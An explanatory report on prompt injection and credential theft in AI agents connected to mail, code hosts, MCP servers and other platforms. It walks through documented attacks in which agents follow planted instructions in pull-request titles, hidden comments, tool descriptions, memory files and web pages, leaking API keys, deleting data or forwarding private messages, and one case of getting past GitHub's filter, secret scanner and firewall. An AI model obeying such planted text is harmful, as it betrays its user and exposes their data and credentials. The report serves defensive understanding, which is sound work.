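# Prompt injection and credential theft in AI agents connected to several platforms

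## What an agent connected to several platforms is

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so its output causes actions in other systems. A chatbot without tools only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can search a mailbox, open a file, post on a code host or look up a customer, sometimes all within one request. Each service it uses to do this is a platform. People use the word "agent" loosely. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

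Connecting an agent to platforms gives attackers two openings. The first is prompt injection, where a stranger can redirect the agent by putting instructions in text it reads. The second is theft of the agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys, session cookies and tokens that a platform accepts as proof of authority. Someone who steals a credential can enter the platform without going through the agent.

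### An office assistant with four platforms

A company might give an employee an AI agent connected to email, a file store, a code host and a customer database. The table shows what each connection adds. Untrusted text is anything the agent reads that neither its user nor its operator wrote or vouched for.

| Platform | Untrusted text | Private data | Way out of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Messages from anyone | The employee's correspondence | Mail to any address |
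| File store | None | Internal documents | None |
| Code host | Public issues (problem reports that anyone can file) | Private code | Public posts |
| Customer database | None | Customer records | None |

Taken alone, the file store and the database look fairly safe, since no stranger writes to them and nothing leaves them. The assistant weakens that separation. One program can now read a stranger's message, query the database and send mail, and the database has no means of knowing what happens to a record after the assistant has fetched it. (The example is tidier than most offices, where plenty of documents in the file store came from outside.)

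### One request, step by step

The employee types a request to answer a customer's question from that morning about a late order. The software around the model, often called the harness, sends the model this request and a list of the available tools, with each tool's name, description and arguments.

The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names the mail search tool and supplies the search terms. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software reads the tool call, contacts the mail platform with the employee's credential, and receives the customer's message. It then sends the model a new request containing the original conversation, the tool call, and the result. The model now has the order number in its context, which is the text it works from, and emits a second call, this time to the customer database. The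 software runs that call too, and a third call sends the reply. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer without another tool call, or when the loop reaches a limit.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps, so the pattern does not depend on the vendor. The main variation is where the tools run. The developer's application runs most tools. Anthropic's servers run web search and a few others and return the results to the model, and the developer's application may see only the finished response.

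The software resends the conversation on every pass, so a message the model read at the first step is still in its context when it chooses the third call. The employee's request, the tool descriptions and the stranger's mail all reach the model as text in that context, and models sometimes follow instructions in the mail as though the employee had given them. The harness handles every tool call before anything happens on a platform, so the Frontier Model Forum describes it as a natural place for monitoring and enforcement.

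### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for the software that connects the assistant to each platform. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, 2026). The MCP project's introduction compares it to a USB-C port, one socket that fits many devices. An MCP server offers a platform's tools in a standard format. A host, which is the application the employee uses, runs a separate client for each server, finds out which tools the server has, and passes the model's tool calls along. Under a design principle in the MCP architecture documents, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into another server. However, the host combines what the servers return, so the model reads the output of both the mail server and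 the database server even though the mail server cannot query the database server. By July 2026, the project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and Anthropic's own directory had over 950 servers, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026).

### How a user connects a platform

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with the crude way to let software into a mailbox, which is to give it the password. The software has to store the password, usually in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The user cannot shut out one application without changing the password, which shuts out all the others too, and a breach at any one of them exposes everything the password protects.

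OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, gives the software a credential of its own. For the office assistant and its mail, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The employee clicks a button to connect mail, and the assistant's software sends the employee's browser to a sign-in page that the mail provider runs. The request includes the scope the software wants, which is the list of actions and data that the eventual token will permit.
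2. The employee signs in on the provider's page. The assistant never receives the password.
3. The provider shows a consent screen with the name of the application and the access it wants, and the employee clicks Allow.
4. The provider sends the browser back to the assistant's software with a temporary code. The software exchanges that code for an access token.
5. From then on the software presents the token when it asks the mail platform for something. The platform checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and then serves it.

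An OAuth access token lets software act on a user's account within stated limits, without the user's password. Access tokens usually expire, so the provider may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without another sign-in.

The protection a consent screen gives depends on what the software requests. According to Anthropic's connector documentation, its assistant Claude requests the scopes that a connector lists as required. If the connector lists none, Claude requests those published by the connector's authorization server, which may be broader than the connector needs. Even a well-chosen scope grants a kind of access without limiting it to what the current task needs. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* states that Claude mirrors the permissions the user already has in Google's mail, calendar and file services. This prevents an employee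 from using the assistant to see a colleague's files, but it does not restrict Claude to the one message in the employee's inbox that a task requires.

In 2026 Anthropic added a way for an administrator to authorize a connector once for an entire organisation. Employees then find it connected when they first log in, without seeing a consent screen. This saves them setup steps, but it also removes the point at which they might have read the list of permissions and refused.

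### Where the credentials sit

In the loop above, a credential is needed only when software carries out a tool call on a platform. The model does not need to see it. Where the software keeps it the rest of the time varies widely.

Tools that run on the employee's own computer commonly take credentials from environment variables, which are values a program receives when it starts, or from a configuration file that supplies those values. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization rules, local servers should get their credentials from the environment. Many of these credentials are API keys, strings that identify a caller and often work until somebody cancels them. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports unencrypted keys in local files across a number of MCP tools, including official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps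 as well as third-party servers.

An assistant's vendor can hold the tokens for remote connectors. Anthropic keeps them encrypted in what it calls a token vault. Its services retrieve them to fulfil a user's request, and it deletes them when the user disconnects the connector. Extensions that run locally instead store their credentials on the user's device.

An agent that operates a web browser can work without its own tokens, because it can use a browser where the user has already signed in or sign in with saved passwords. *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a trade-press article in The Hacker News, points out that this looks to the platform like the employee logging in. There is no consent screen and no separate scope, and the agent can generally do whatever the employee could do in that browser. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials.

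A fourth party, the operator of a remote MCP server, may also hold a credential for the platform. Such a server often sits between the assistant and the platform, accepting one token from the assistant and using another to reach the platform. Zhou and colleagues found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 servers they could test in full. An employee who connects one of these servers is trusting its operator as well as the assistant's vendor and the platform.

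Estimates of how common each method is differ widely. Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025), a security vendor's study of server code on GitHub, found that 53% of servers relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Zhou and colleagues probed 7,973 live remote servers and found that about 30% used OAuth, 29% used a static token or key, and just over 40% required no authentication. These results are compatible because code on GitHub includes many tools that people run on their own machines, where static keys are the norm, while OAuth suits servers that many users reach over a network. The 40% figure is probably less serious than it sounds, since most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues looked into appeared to be tests or demonstrations. One, however, let anybody query more than 5,000 records from a company's customer system. Neither study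 counted users, so neither measures the share of working agents that depend on a poorly protected key.

### Steering the agent and holding its keys

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in untrusted text and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email from an unknown sender whose hidden instructions direct a mail agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them. Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration. The same attack on the office assistant could also exfiltrate the customer database, because the assistant can read customer records and send mail.

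The attacker in this case never holds a credential. The assistant's own software makes every request to a platform, using a valid token, and the attacker can obtain only what the assistant's tools allow. The attack fails if the assistant doesn't read the message or the model doesn't follow the instructions in it.

In credential theft, the attacker copies a working token or key, perhaps from a configuration file, and uses it from another computer, so success does not depend on how the model responds. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treats this as a separate risk. Agents authenticate with secret keys or tokens, which attackers can steal when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among agents or protect them poorly.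 A thief who then acts under the agent's identity bypasses any restraints the developers built into the agent's behaviour.

The thief is limited by the token's scope and lifetime, which can be wider than the limits on the assistant. If the assistant has no tool for deleting files but its token permits deletion, the thief can delete files. Credential theft and prompt injection also need different remedies. Cancelling the token locks the thief out, but it stops injection only by disconnecting the assistant. Once the employee reconnects it, a new malicious email is as dangerous as before. Training a model to ignore suspicious instructions does not stop a thief who never contacts the model.

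Either failure can lead to the other. An injected instruction may cause an agent with access to local files to read a stored key and send it out. The Frontier Model Forum says that an injection that does little harm to a tightly confined agent could cause exfiltration or unauthorised changes if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. Conversely, somebody with a stolen token for the file store could leave a document there containing instructions for the assistant. The file store's entry under "untrusted text" in the table would then be wrong, and the company might not know it.

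### The confused deputy

Security engineers called the first of these failures the "confused deputy" problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about a decade earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to record statistics about its use, so they gave it permission to write files in its home directory, where the statistics file was. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

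Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found them all inadequate. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because customers had good reasons to name such files. It could check for the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the check whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler received the extra licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the customer to write the debugging output and authority from the company to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file.

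A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The office assistant closely fits this description because it holds the employee's access to the customer database and a stranger's email prompts it to use that access. The database accepts the assistant's token as valid, much as Tymshare's operating system did with the licence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply the term to a procurement agent with broad access to finance, mail and contracts. In their scenario, an attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out every action.

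Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it. This remedy applies only partly to agents. The Tymshare customer controlled only a file name, and the compiler's code determined what happened to that file, whereas a stranger can propose an agent's entire action in an email. The compiler's programmers also knew, for each file it wrote, whose authority they meant it to use. The assistant's tool calls all come from a single context that contains both the employee's request and the stranger's email, and an ordinary tool call doesn't record which one prompted it.

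## How text that an agent reads can redirect it

Developers were combining their own instructions with strangers' text well before they built agents. In 2022, the usual way to make an application from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was to write an instruction, such as to translate a sentence into French, paste the customer's text after it, and send everything to the model as a single string. In September of that year, Riley Goodside showed that the pasted text could override the developer's instruction. Goodside replaced the customer's text with a sentence that asked for a taunt instead of a translation, and GPT-3 produced the taunt. It did so again when the instruction warned that the text might contain tricks.

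The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the technique in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The name refers to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor typed as a username into its query. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The program sends the query and the username separately, and the database treats the username only as a value.

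Willison hoped for a similar interface to language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. Niel Thiart pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had both slots, and that text in the data slot could still redirect it. Goodside suggested putting the customer's text in quotation marks within a fixed format, but Brian Mastenbrook found a way around that. Others proposed using a second model to detect the attack, but Marco Buono showed that the same text could defeat the second model too. Four days after the first post, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In April 2023 he added a note to the first post, saying that the two-slot solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the design of language models at the time.

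Early prompt injections mostly caused embarrassment. A recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which could only post replies, used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. Strangers got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

### When the attacker is not the user

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described an attack they called indirect prompt injection. The attacker, who takes no part in the conversation, puts instructions in material that an application will fetch, and an innocent user sets off the attack by asking an ordinary question. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built with GPT-4. In one test, Bing Chat followed hidden text on the web page open in the user's browser.

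Greshake and colleagues described several ways to get the text to a model. An attacker can leave it on a public page for a search to retrieve, email it directly, or get users to copy it from a website and paste it into a chatbot. The text could then be used to steal data, commit fraud, produce false summaries, or spread messages from one mail assistant to the next. They compared reading untrusted text to running a stranger's program, except that the stranger might only need to state a goal and could leave the model to work out the details. Their demonstrations showed that these attacks were possible on the systems of early 2023, but did not measure how often they worked. Still, the paper already describes an attack on a system very like the office assistant.

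People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. In his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking means trying to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection covers only attacks on applications that join trusted text to untrusted text. Usage still varies, and Greshake and colleagues also apply "prompt injection" to users getting round content restrictions.

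The user is the victim of an indirect prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and usually wants the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Safety filters are a poor defence against indirect injection because the planted instruction may contain nothing objectionable. Forwarding an email, for example, is one of the office assistant's normal jobs, and whether it does harm depends on who wanted it forwarded.

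### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the employee's request and the stranger's mail as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Labels in the sequence mark which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give those parts different authority. But the labels are tokens too, and a model learns how much weight to give them the same way it learns everything else. No separate mechanism stops a sentence in a tool result from influencing the next tool call as strongly as the employee's request does. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the way a passage sounds affects which speaker a model attributes it to more than its label does.

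Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, give a compact notation for what happens next. An agent has a model $M$ and a set of tools, and it receives a user's task $T_u$. At step $i$ the model issues a tool call $C_i$, software executes it, and the result comes back as an observation $O_i$. If there is no attack, the agent's final response is

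$$R = M(T_u, (C_1, O_1), \ldots, (C_n, O_n))$$

In words, the model works out its answer from the task and the full record of calls and results. In an attack, the observation at some step $t$ contains text that an attacker planted. A prime marks it as altered, and the model's next call becomes

$$C'_{t+1} = M(T_u, (C_1, O_1), \ldots, (C_t, O'_t))$$

The model receives the same task and genuine history, but one altered result changes its next call. For the office assistant, $T_u$ is the request to answer a customer about a late order, $C_1$ is the mail search, $O'_1$ is a message with a planted instruction, and $C'_2$ might be a database query for other customers' records. The software runs $C'_2$ like any other call, and the planted instruction can steer later steps too.

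Only one item inside the brackets has changed. The employee made a reasonable request, the mail search returned the right message, and the model is the same one that worked properly yesterday. Someone who tested each part separately could easily find nothing wrong.

The notation separates the task from the observations, which resembles the interface Willison wanted, but a real agent's model receives them together in one sequence. The notation also covers only attacks that arrive in tool results. A tool's description reaches the model before it has called any tool, and notes from an earlier session can too, so representing an attack through either would require a prime on a different term.

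### The comparison with SQL injection

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison with SQL injection that gave prompt injection its name had become dangerous. A database engine carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query. Because the engine processes the two differently, a parameterised query can keep them apart whatever the visitor types. Some other old attacks have similar fixes, such as processors that tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the tags.

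A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line requesting approval. The recruiter's request and the candidate's line are both just text from which the model predicts. Detection, training and markers around the data are all attempts to add the missing distinction. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

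Security staff who know SQL injection may wrongly expect a similar fix for prompt injection. David C warns them against any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and against filters that search for known bad phrases, because an instruction can be reworded in endless ways. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few of those sites had protected themselves. Although SQL injection has a proper fix, it took a decade of breaches before better defaults spread.

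Next-token prediction is a weaker reason than it sounds for thinking that prompt injection may never be fixed. Models learn many distinctions that nobody built into them, such as those of grammar, and training could in principle make them rarely obey planted text. David C's argument does show, however, that training offers no guarantee of protection. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection for every possible username, whereas a trained habit is most dependable on inputs like those in training, and an attacker chooses the input. Anyone can write to a mail assistant and keep rewording the message until one version works, so even a low failure rate is less reassuring than it would be if failures were random.

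David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy Hardy described in 1988. On this view, developers should assume that some attacks will get through and should limit the damage those attacks can do.

Engineers who want to enforce a boundary outside the model also assume that an attacker may control $C'_{t+1}$. The software that executes tool calls can still block it, and can apply its rules as strictly as a database engine does. David C recommends such safeguards, which he calls deterministic because they do not depend on a language model's judgement. He points to 2025 work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH as one of the first major publications on the approach. He also likes a rule from a public exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from someone drops to that person's privileges.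 The office assistant would lose access to the customer database as soon as it opened a stranger's email, because the stranger has no such access.

This rule would block the attack in the formula, but it would also block the employee's honest request, because answering a question about a late order requires both the customer's email and the customer's record. A workable rule has to be subtler, and somebody has to decide which calls a given task justifies. A check on tool calls also won't catch every harm. If planted text causes the assistant to misreport an email, there may be no suspicious call to refuse. The outside boundary limits what a misdirected agent can do but doesn't prevent the misdirection. David C advises anyone who cannot tolerate the remaining risk that the system may not be a good use for a language model.

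### The channels

Anything that enters the model's context can carry an instruction. Web pages are the easiest channel to study because researchers can visit them directly. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fabricated customer comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts, many of them invisible to a human visitor, aimed at AI systems that screen advertisements for scams. A browser doesn't display everything in a page's code, but a model may receive all of it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this attack working against a real ad checker. A screening system that read only the displayed text would avoid the hidden attempts, but about 38% of the injections Unit 42 detected across the web were visible.

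Messages and work tickets inside a company can also redirect an agent. Microsoft offers an MCP server that lets coding agents use Azure DevOps, its service for hosting code and managing work on it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, researchers found that someone with access to a single project could hide instructions in a comment in the description of a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Reviewers do not see the comment in the Azure DevOps interface, but the platform returns it to software that requests the description. The agent has the signed-in user's permissions, so it can act in any project that user can access, including ones the attacker cannot. eSecurity Planet recommends least privilege (granting only the access the current task needs) and monitoring what agents do.

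The attacker in the Azure DevOps case needs access to one project, so they could be a contractor or a colleague. When an agent has wide permissions, text from anyone with narrower permissions is a risk. Companies tend to think of untrusted text as email from outside, which was the channel for EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Tool descriptions are a less obvious channel, and they can redirect an agent even if it never calls the tool. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack on an agent connected to two MCP servers, a genuine one for WhatsApp and a malicious one. The description of a tool on the malicious server contained instructions about the WhatsApp tools, and the agent followed them and sent the user's message history to the attacker. The malicious server had no access to WhatsApp. MCP's principle that one server should not see into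 another gave little protection, because the model read text from both servers in the same context. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the agent could read the messages as the user could.

The malicious server could also show a harmless description when the user approved the tool and substitute the harmful one later. A host can prevent this by holding each tool to the description the user approved, but that doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start and the user approved it without reading it.

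Stored memory lets an injection outlast the conversation in which it arrived. Greshake and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023. In coding agents, the memory is often a plain file of instructions that the agent loads at the start of every session. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July 2026, describes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the intruder pasted hacking instructions into such a file once, and every later session followed them.

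By Willison's definition, the Mexican case was a jailbreak, because the intruder was the agent's user. The same file can carry an injection if an outsider can write to it, perhaps by adding a poisoned copy to a shared project. Check Point Research also reports self-spreading malware that installed itself permanently in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in other coding tools as it moved between machines. Some of these attacks did not need to mislead the model, because certain project settings made the agent's software run a command directly. Developers have patched the specific flaws that Check Point Research found, but several popular coding agents still load and trust project files automatically. Deleting the message or page that first carried an injection leaves the stored copy in place, so someone has to find and delete that too.

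### Attacks in live use

In April 2026, Google published the results of an unusually broad search for real prompt injection attacks. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of such attacks. Most of the matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to classify the matches by intent, and people reviewed the results.

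Much of what remained was fairly benign. The injections included pranks, notes from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include some context, and attempts to make assistants recommend one business over its competitors. Some owners wanted AI agents to stay away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several sites tried to get the reader's assistant to delete files. These attempts were crude, and Google's example of data theft was a site owner's experiment. The researchers found no significant use of the more advanced exfiltration methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

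The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no page count with that percentage, so the rise could be from dozens of pages or from thousands. The archive also omits most social media and anything behind a login, and a search for familiar phrases tends to miss attackers who deliberately avoid them. Check Point Research cites a separate scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found roughly 15,300 injections, or about one in 78,000. About 70% of these were in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

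Unit 42 makes the bolder claim that attackers are now "actively" weaponising indirect injection, and gives 12 cases. One personal blog contained an instruction for any AI reader to print the word "cabbage" five million times. A spa in Costa Rica sought glowing reviews. Other pages contained instructions for an agent to buy running shoes, send $5,000 to somebody's payment account or delete a database. Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aim was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't report how many cases these percentages are based on. They would roughly fit a sample as small as 21, though the true number may be much larger.

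Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can seldom see whether an attempt worked. It therefore rates a hidden instruction for an agent to delete its database as critical. Google's researchers thought a similar instruction to delete a user's files was unlikely to succeed. Google's assessment fits the 12 cases better, several of which look like jokes.

Check Point Research counted the prompts that its own monitoring flagged as malicious. Detections among short prompts stayed broadly stable in early 2026, while detections among long ones rose about fivefold between March and May and approached 1% of everything observed in May. Long prompts usually contain documents, web pages or the output of other tools, so Check Point Research reads the rise as a sign that indirect injection is becoming an operational threat. That is plausible, but the rise covers only three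 months, and a prompt's length is weak evidence of who wrote the suspicious part. Google's first search mostly returned innocent articles about prompt injection, and some of the rise could be similar false alarms as agents read more documents.

Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Forcepoint all sell defences against these attacks, and the article from Palo Alto's Unit 42 lists the company's products alongside its findings. Forcepoint published its own evidence of web injections in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google builds AI assistants and has reason to reassure their users, but it also expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication. The claim that attempts are increasing is more credible because companies with different commercial interests agree on it.

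None of these figures measures how many agents followed injected instructions. The public scans also cover the channel where untargeted attempts are most likely to appear, and a carefully written email to one company's assistant would not show up in Common Crawl.

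## How an agent's credentials are exposed or stolen

An attacker can steal an agent's credentials from the agent, from a company that holds them for many customers, or from the user's own computer. Credentials can also leak during ordinary work, without an attacker. Cases of all four kinds became public between August 2025 and November 2026, and they differ a good deal in what the attacker had to do and who could have prevented the loss.

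### Keys that the agent published

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs when something happens in a GitHub project, such as a new pull request. Project maintainers use it to have AI agents review proposed changes or sort incoming issues. The agent needs an API key to reach its model and usually a GitHub token to post its results. The job supplies both when it starts, along with any other secrets the maintainers have given it. An agent that can run commands inside the job can often read all of these secrets.

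In October 2025 the security engineer Aonan Guan told Anthropic that a stranger could redirect Claude Code Security Review, the company's agent for checking pull requests. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), the agent read each pull request's title as part of its task, and instructions in the title could make it run a command and include the output in its review. Anthropic asked whether this could expose anything more sensitive, and Guan showed that it could expose credentials.

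SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan named the method "Comment and Control", a pun on "command and control", the outside servers that criminals use to direct malware and collect what it steals. This attack needs no such server, because the instructions arrive and the stolen key leaves through GitHub. It usually needs no action from a victim either, because many of these jobs start as soon as a stranger opens a pull request or files an issue. A mail assistant, by contrast, reads a malicious message only when its user asks for something.

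Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then tested two more agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles issues, publicly posted its own Gemini API key. GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because GitHub had added three protections outside the model: a filter on the agent's environment, a scanner that looks for secrets, and a firewall on its network connections. Guan got past all three with instructions hidden in a comment that GitHub doesn't display. The attack required a maintainer, who saw only a normal issue, to assign it to Copilot.

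David C advised putting deterministic safeguards around the model, and GitHub had done so, but such safeguards protect only the routes they cover. A coding agent has to reach GitHub to do its job, so its firewall must allow traffic to GitHub, and stolen credentials could be sent out that way.

Lyons reports that the researchers demonstrated, across the three products, that an attacker could obtain Anthropic and Gemini API keys, several kinds of GitHub token, and any other secret available to the job, including ones an organisation shares across its projects. The access these credentials give depends on the project. A model API key mostly lets the thief run up a bill, while a GitHub token with write access might let them change the code. Lyons describes no criminal use of these attacks.

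Not every project that ran these agents was exposed. According to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, GitHub Actions by default withholds secrets from pull requests from a fork, which is a stranger's copy of the project. But an AI reviewer needs a model key to work, so a maintainer who wants it to check strangers' contributions has a reason to choose a setup that supplies one. The default also doesn't cover issues, and the Gemini attack came through an issue.

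All three vendors paid Guan's team a bounty. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100 in November 2025. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first called the problem a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. None published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws that many companies check automatically. Guan objected that some users had set their projects to stay on a vulnerable version and might never find out about the flaw. None of the vendors answered Lyons's questions.

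The lack of vendor advisories is partly defensible, because an advisory normally names a fixed version and no version of these agents fully resists prompt injection. Anthropic instead updated its documentation to warn that the action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. The documentation also recommends a GitHub setting that makes outside contributions wait for a maintainer's approval. This advice is sound, but people who installed the agent months earlier have no reason to reread the documentation. An advisory could have brought them the same warning.

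Guan recommends least privilege. An agent that summarises issues doesn't need a token that can write to the project, and one that reviews code may not need to run commands. NVIDIA, whose security staff attack agents to test them, also recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's reach. It notes that the conventional advice is to supply secrets as environment variables to keep them off disk. This protects them only if the program receiving them won't print them at an outsider's request.

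### Tokens stolen from the company behind an integration

In August 2025, a thief whom Google tracks as UNC6395 stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, including an AI chat agent named Drift. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and the tokens gave Drift access to each customer's Salesforce system. The thief used the tokens directly, without prompt injection or any involvement of Drift's model.

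Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a thief exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August to at least 18 August. The data included support cases, customer accounts, staff records and sales prospects. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Google found no flaw in the core Salesforce platform. Salesforce answered the thief's queries because they came with valid tokens for an application that its customers had approved.

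The thief probably wanted more credentials, rather than the customer data itself. Larsen and colleagues reach this judgement, and observed searches of the exported records for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Support cases are a likely place to find these because people who need help sometimes paste in a key or a password. One set of stolen tokens could therefore give the thief access to systems that Drift had never connected to.

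Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, according to the security company Field Effect. The next day, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active access and refresh token for Drift. This shut the thief out of Salesforce but did not disable an Amazon key that the thief had already found in a support case. Google told affected companies to search their own records for secrets and replace any they found.

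The theft affected more than Drift's connection to Salesforce, although Salesloft had first indicated that customers without that connection were unaffected. On 28 August Google reported that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The thief could access only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. Google cancelled those tokens, switched off the connection, and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Field Effect writes that Google linked the thief to China, but Google's report names no country.

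A customer with excellent security could still lose data this way because Salesloft held the tokens. The customer did control how much of its Salesforce data Drift could read and whether passwords were stored there. The theft was harder to spot than one by an unknown intruder because the activity appeared under the Drift connection's identity. The thief deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived, and Google told customers to check them for unusual activity by that connection.

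### A stolen login to the agent

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic warned some Claude users that criminals were using their accounts. The criminals had used infostealers, malware that copies passwords, keys and browser data from a computer and sends them to whoever runs the malware. The stolen data included session cookies, which a browser sends to a website to show that its user has already signed in. Someone who loads a copied cookie into another browser does not need the password or the second-factor code.

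*Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes an email in which Anthropic told users that a computer they used with Claude was probably infected with malware and "may have been for some time". Phones and tablets did not seem to be involved, and Anthropic had no reason to think the malware was related to Claude. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, likewise found no sign in the report of a breach in Claude's systems. Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded the unauthorised charges.

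The reported harm was mostly financial, with thieves using model access that the victims had paid for. The OECD incident record *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026) also mentions privacy breaches, but an AI wrote the summary, which gives no example. Model usage is expensive enough to be worth stealing. Okta, which sells sign-in software, cites an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen API key.

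A stolen Claude session could be more useful to a thief if the user has connected other platforms, because whoever holds the session can make requests as the user. The token for the victim's mail would stay in Anthropic's vault, but the thief could presumably have Claude search the mailbox and then read the answer. For the office assistant, one stolen cookie would give the thief access to the mail, the internal documents and the customer database, as far as each connection permits. The thief could also read saved conversations, including anything confidential the user had pasted into them.

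A thief who signs in from another device can't use the account to reach extensions that run locally. This offers little protection if malware is on the same device as the extensions, because it may have copied their credentials directly.

Often the thief wouldn't need Claude to get at the mail. Okta examined a batch of infostealer data that criminals had released free on Telegram on 2 August 2026 to advertise their paid service. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The table gives Okta's counts for the four providers with the most session tokens.

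| Provider | Session tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Infected machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |

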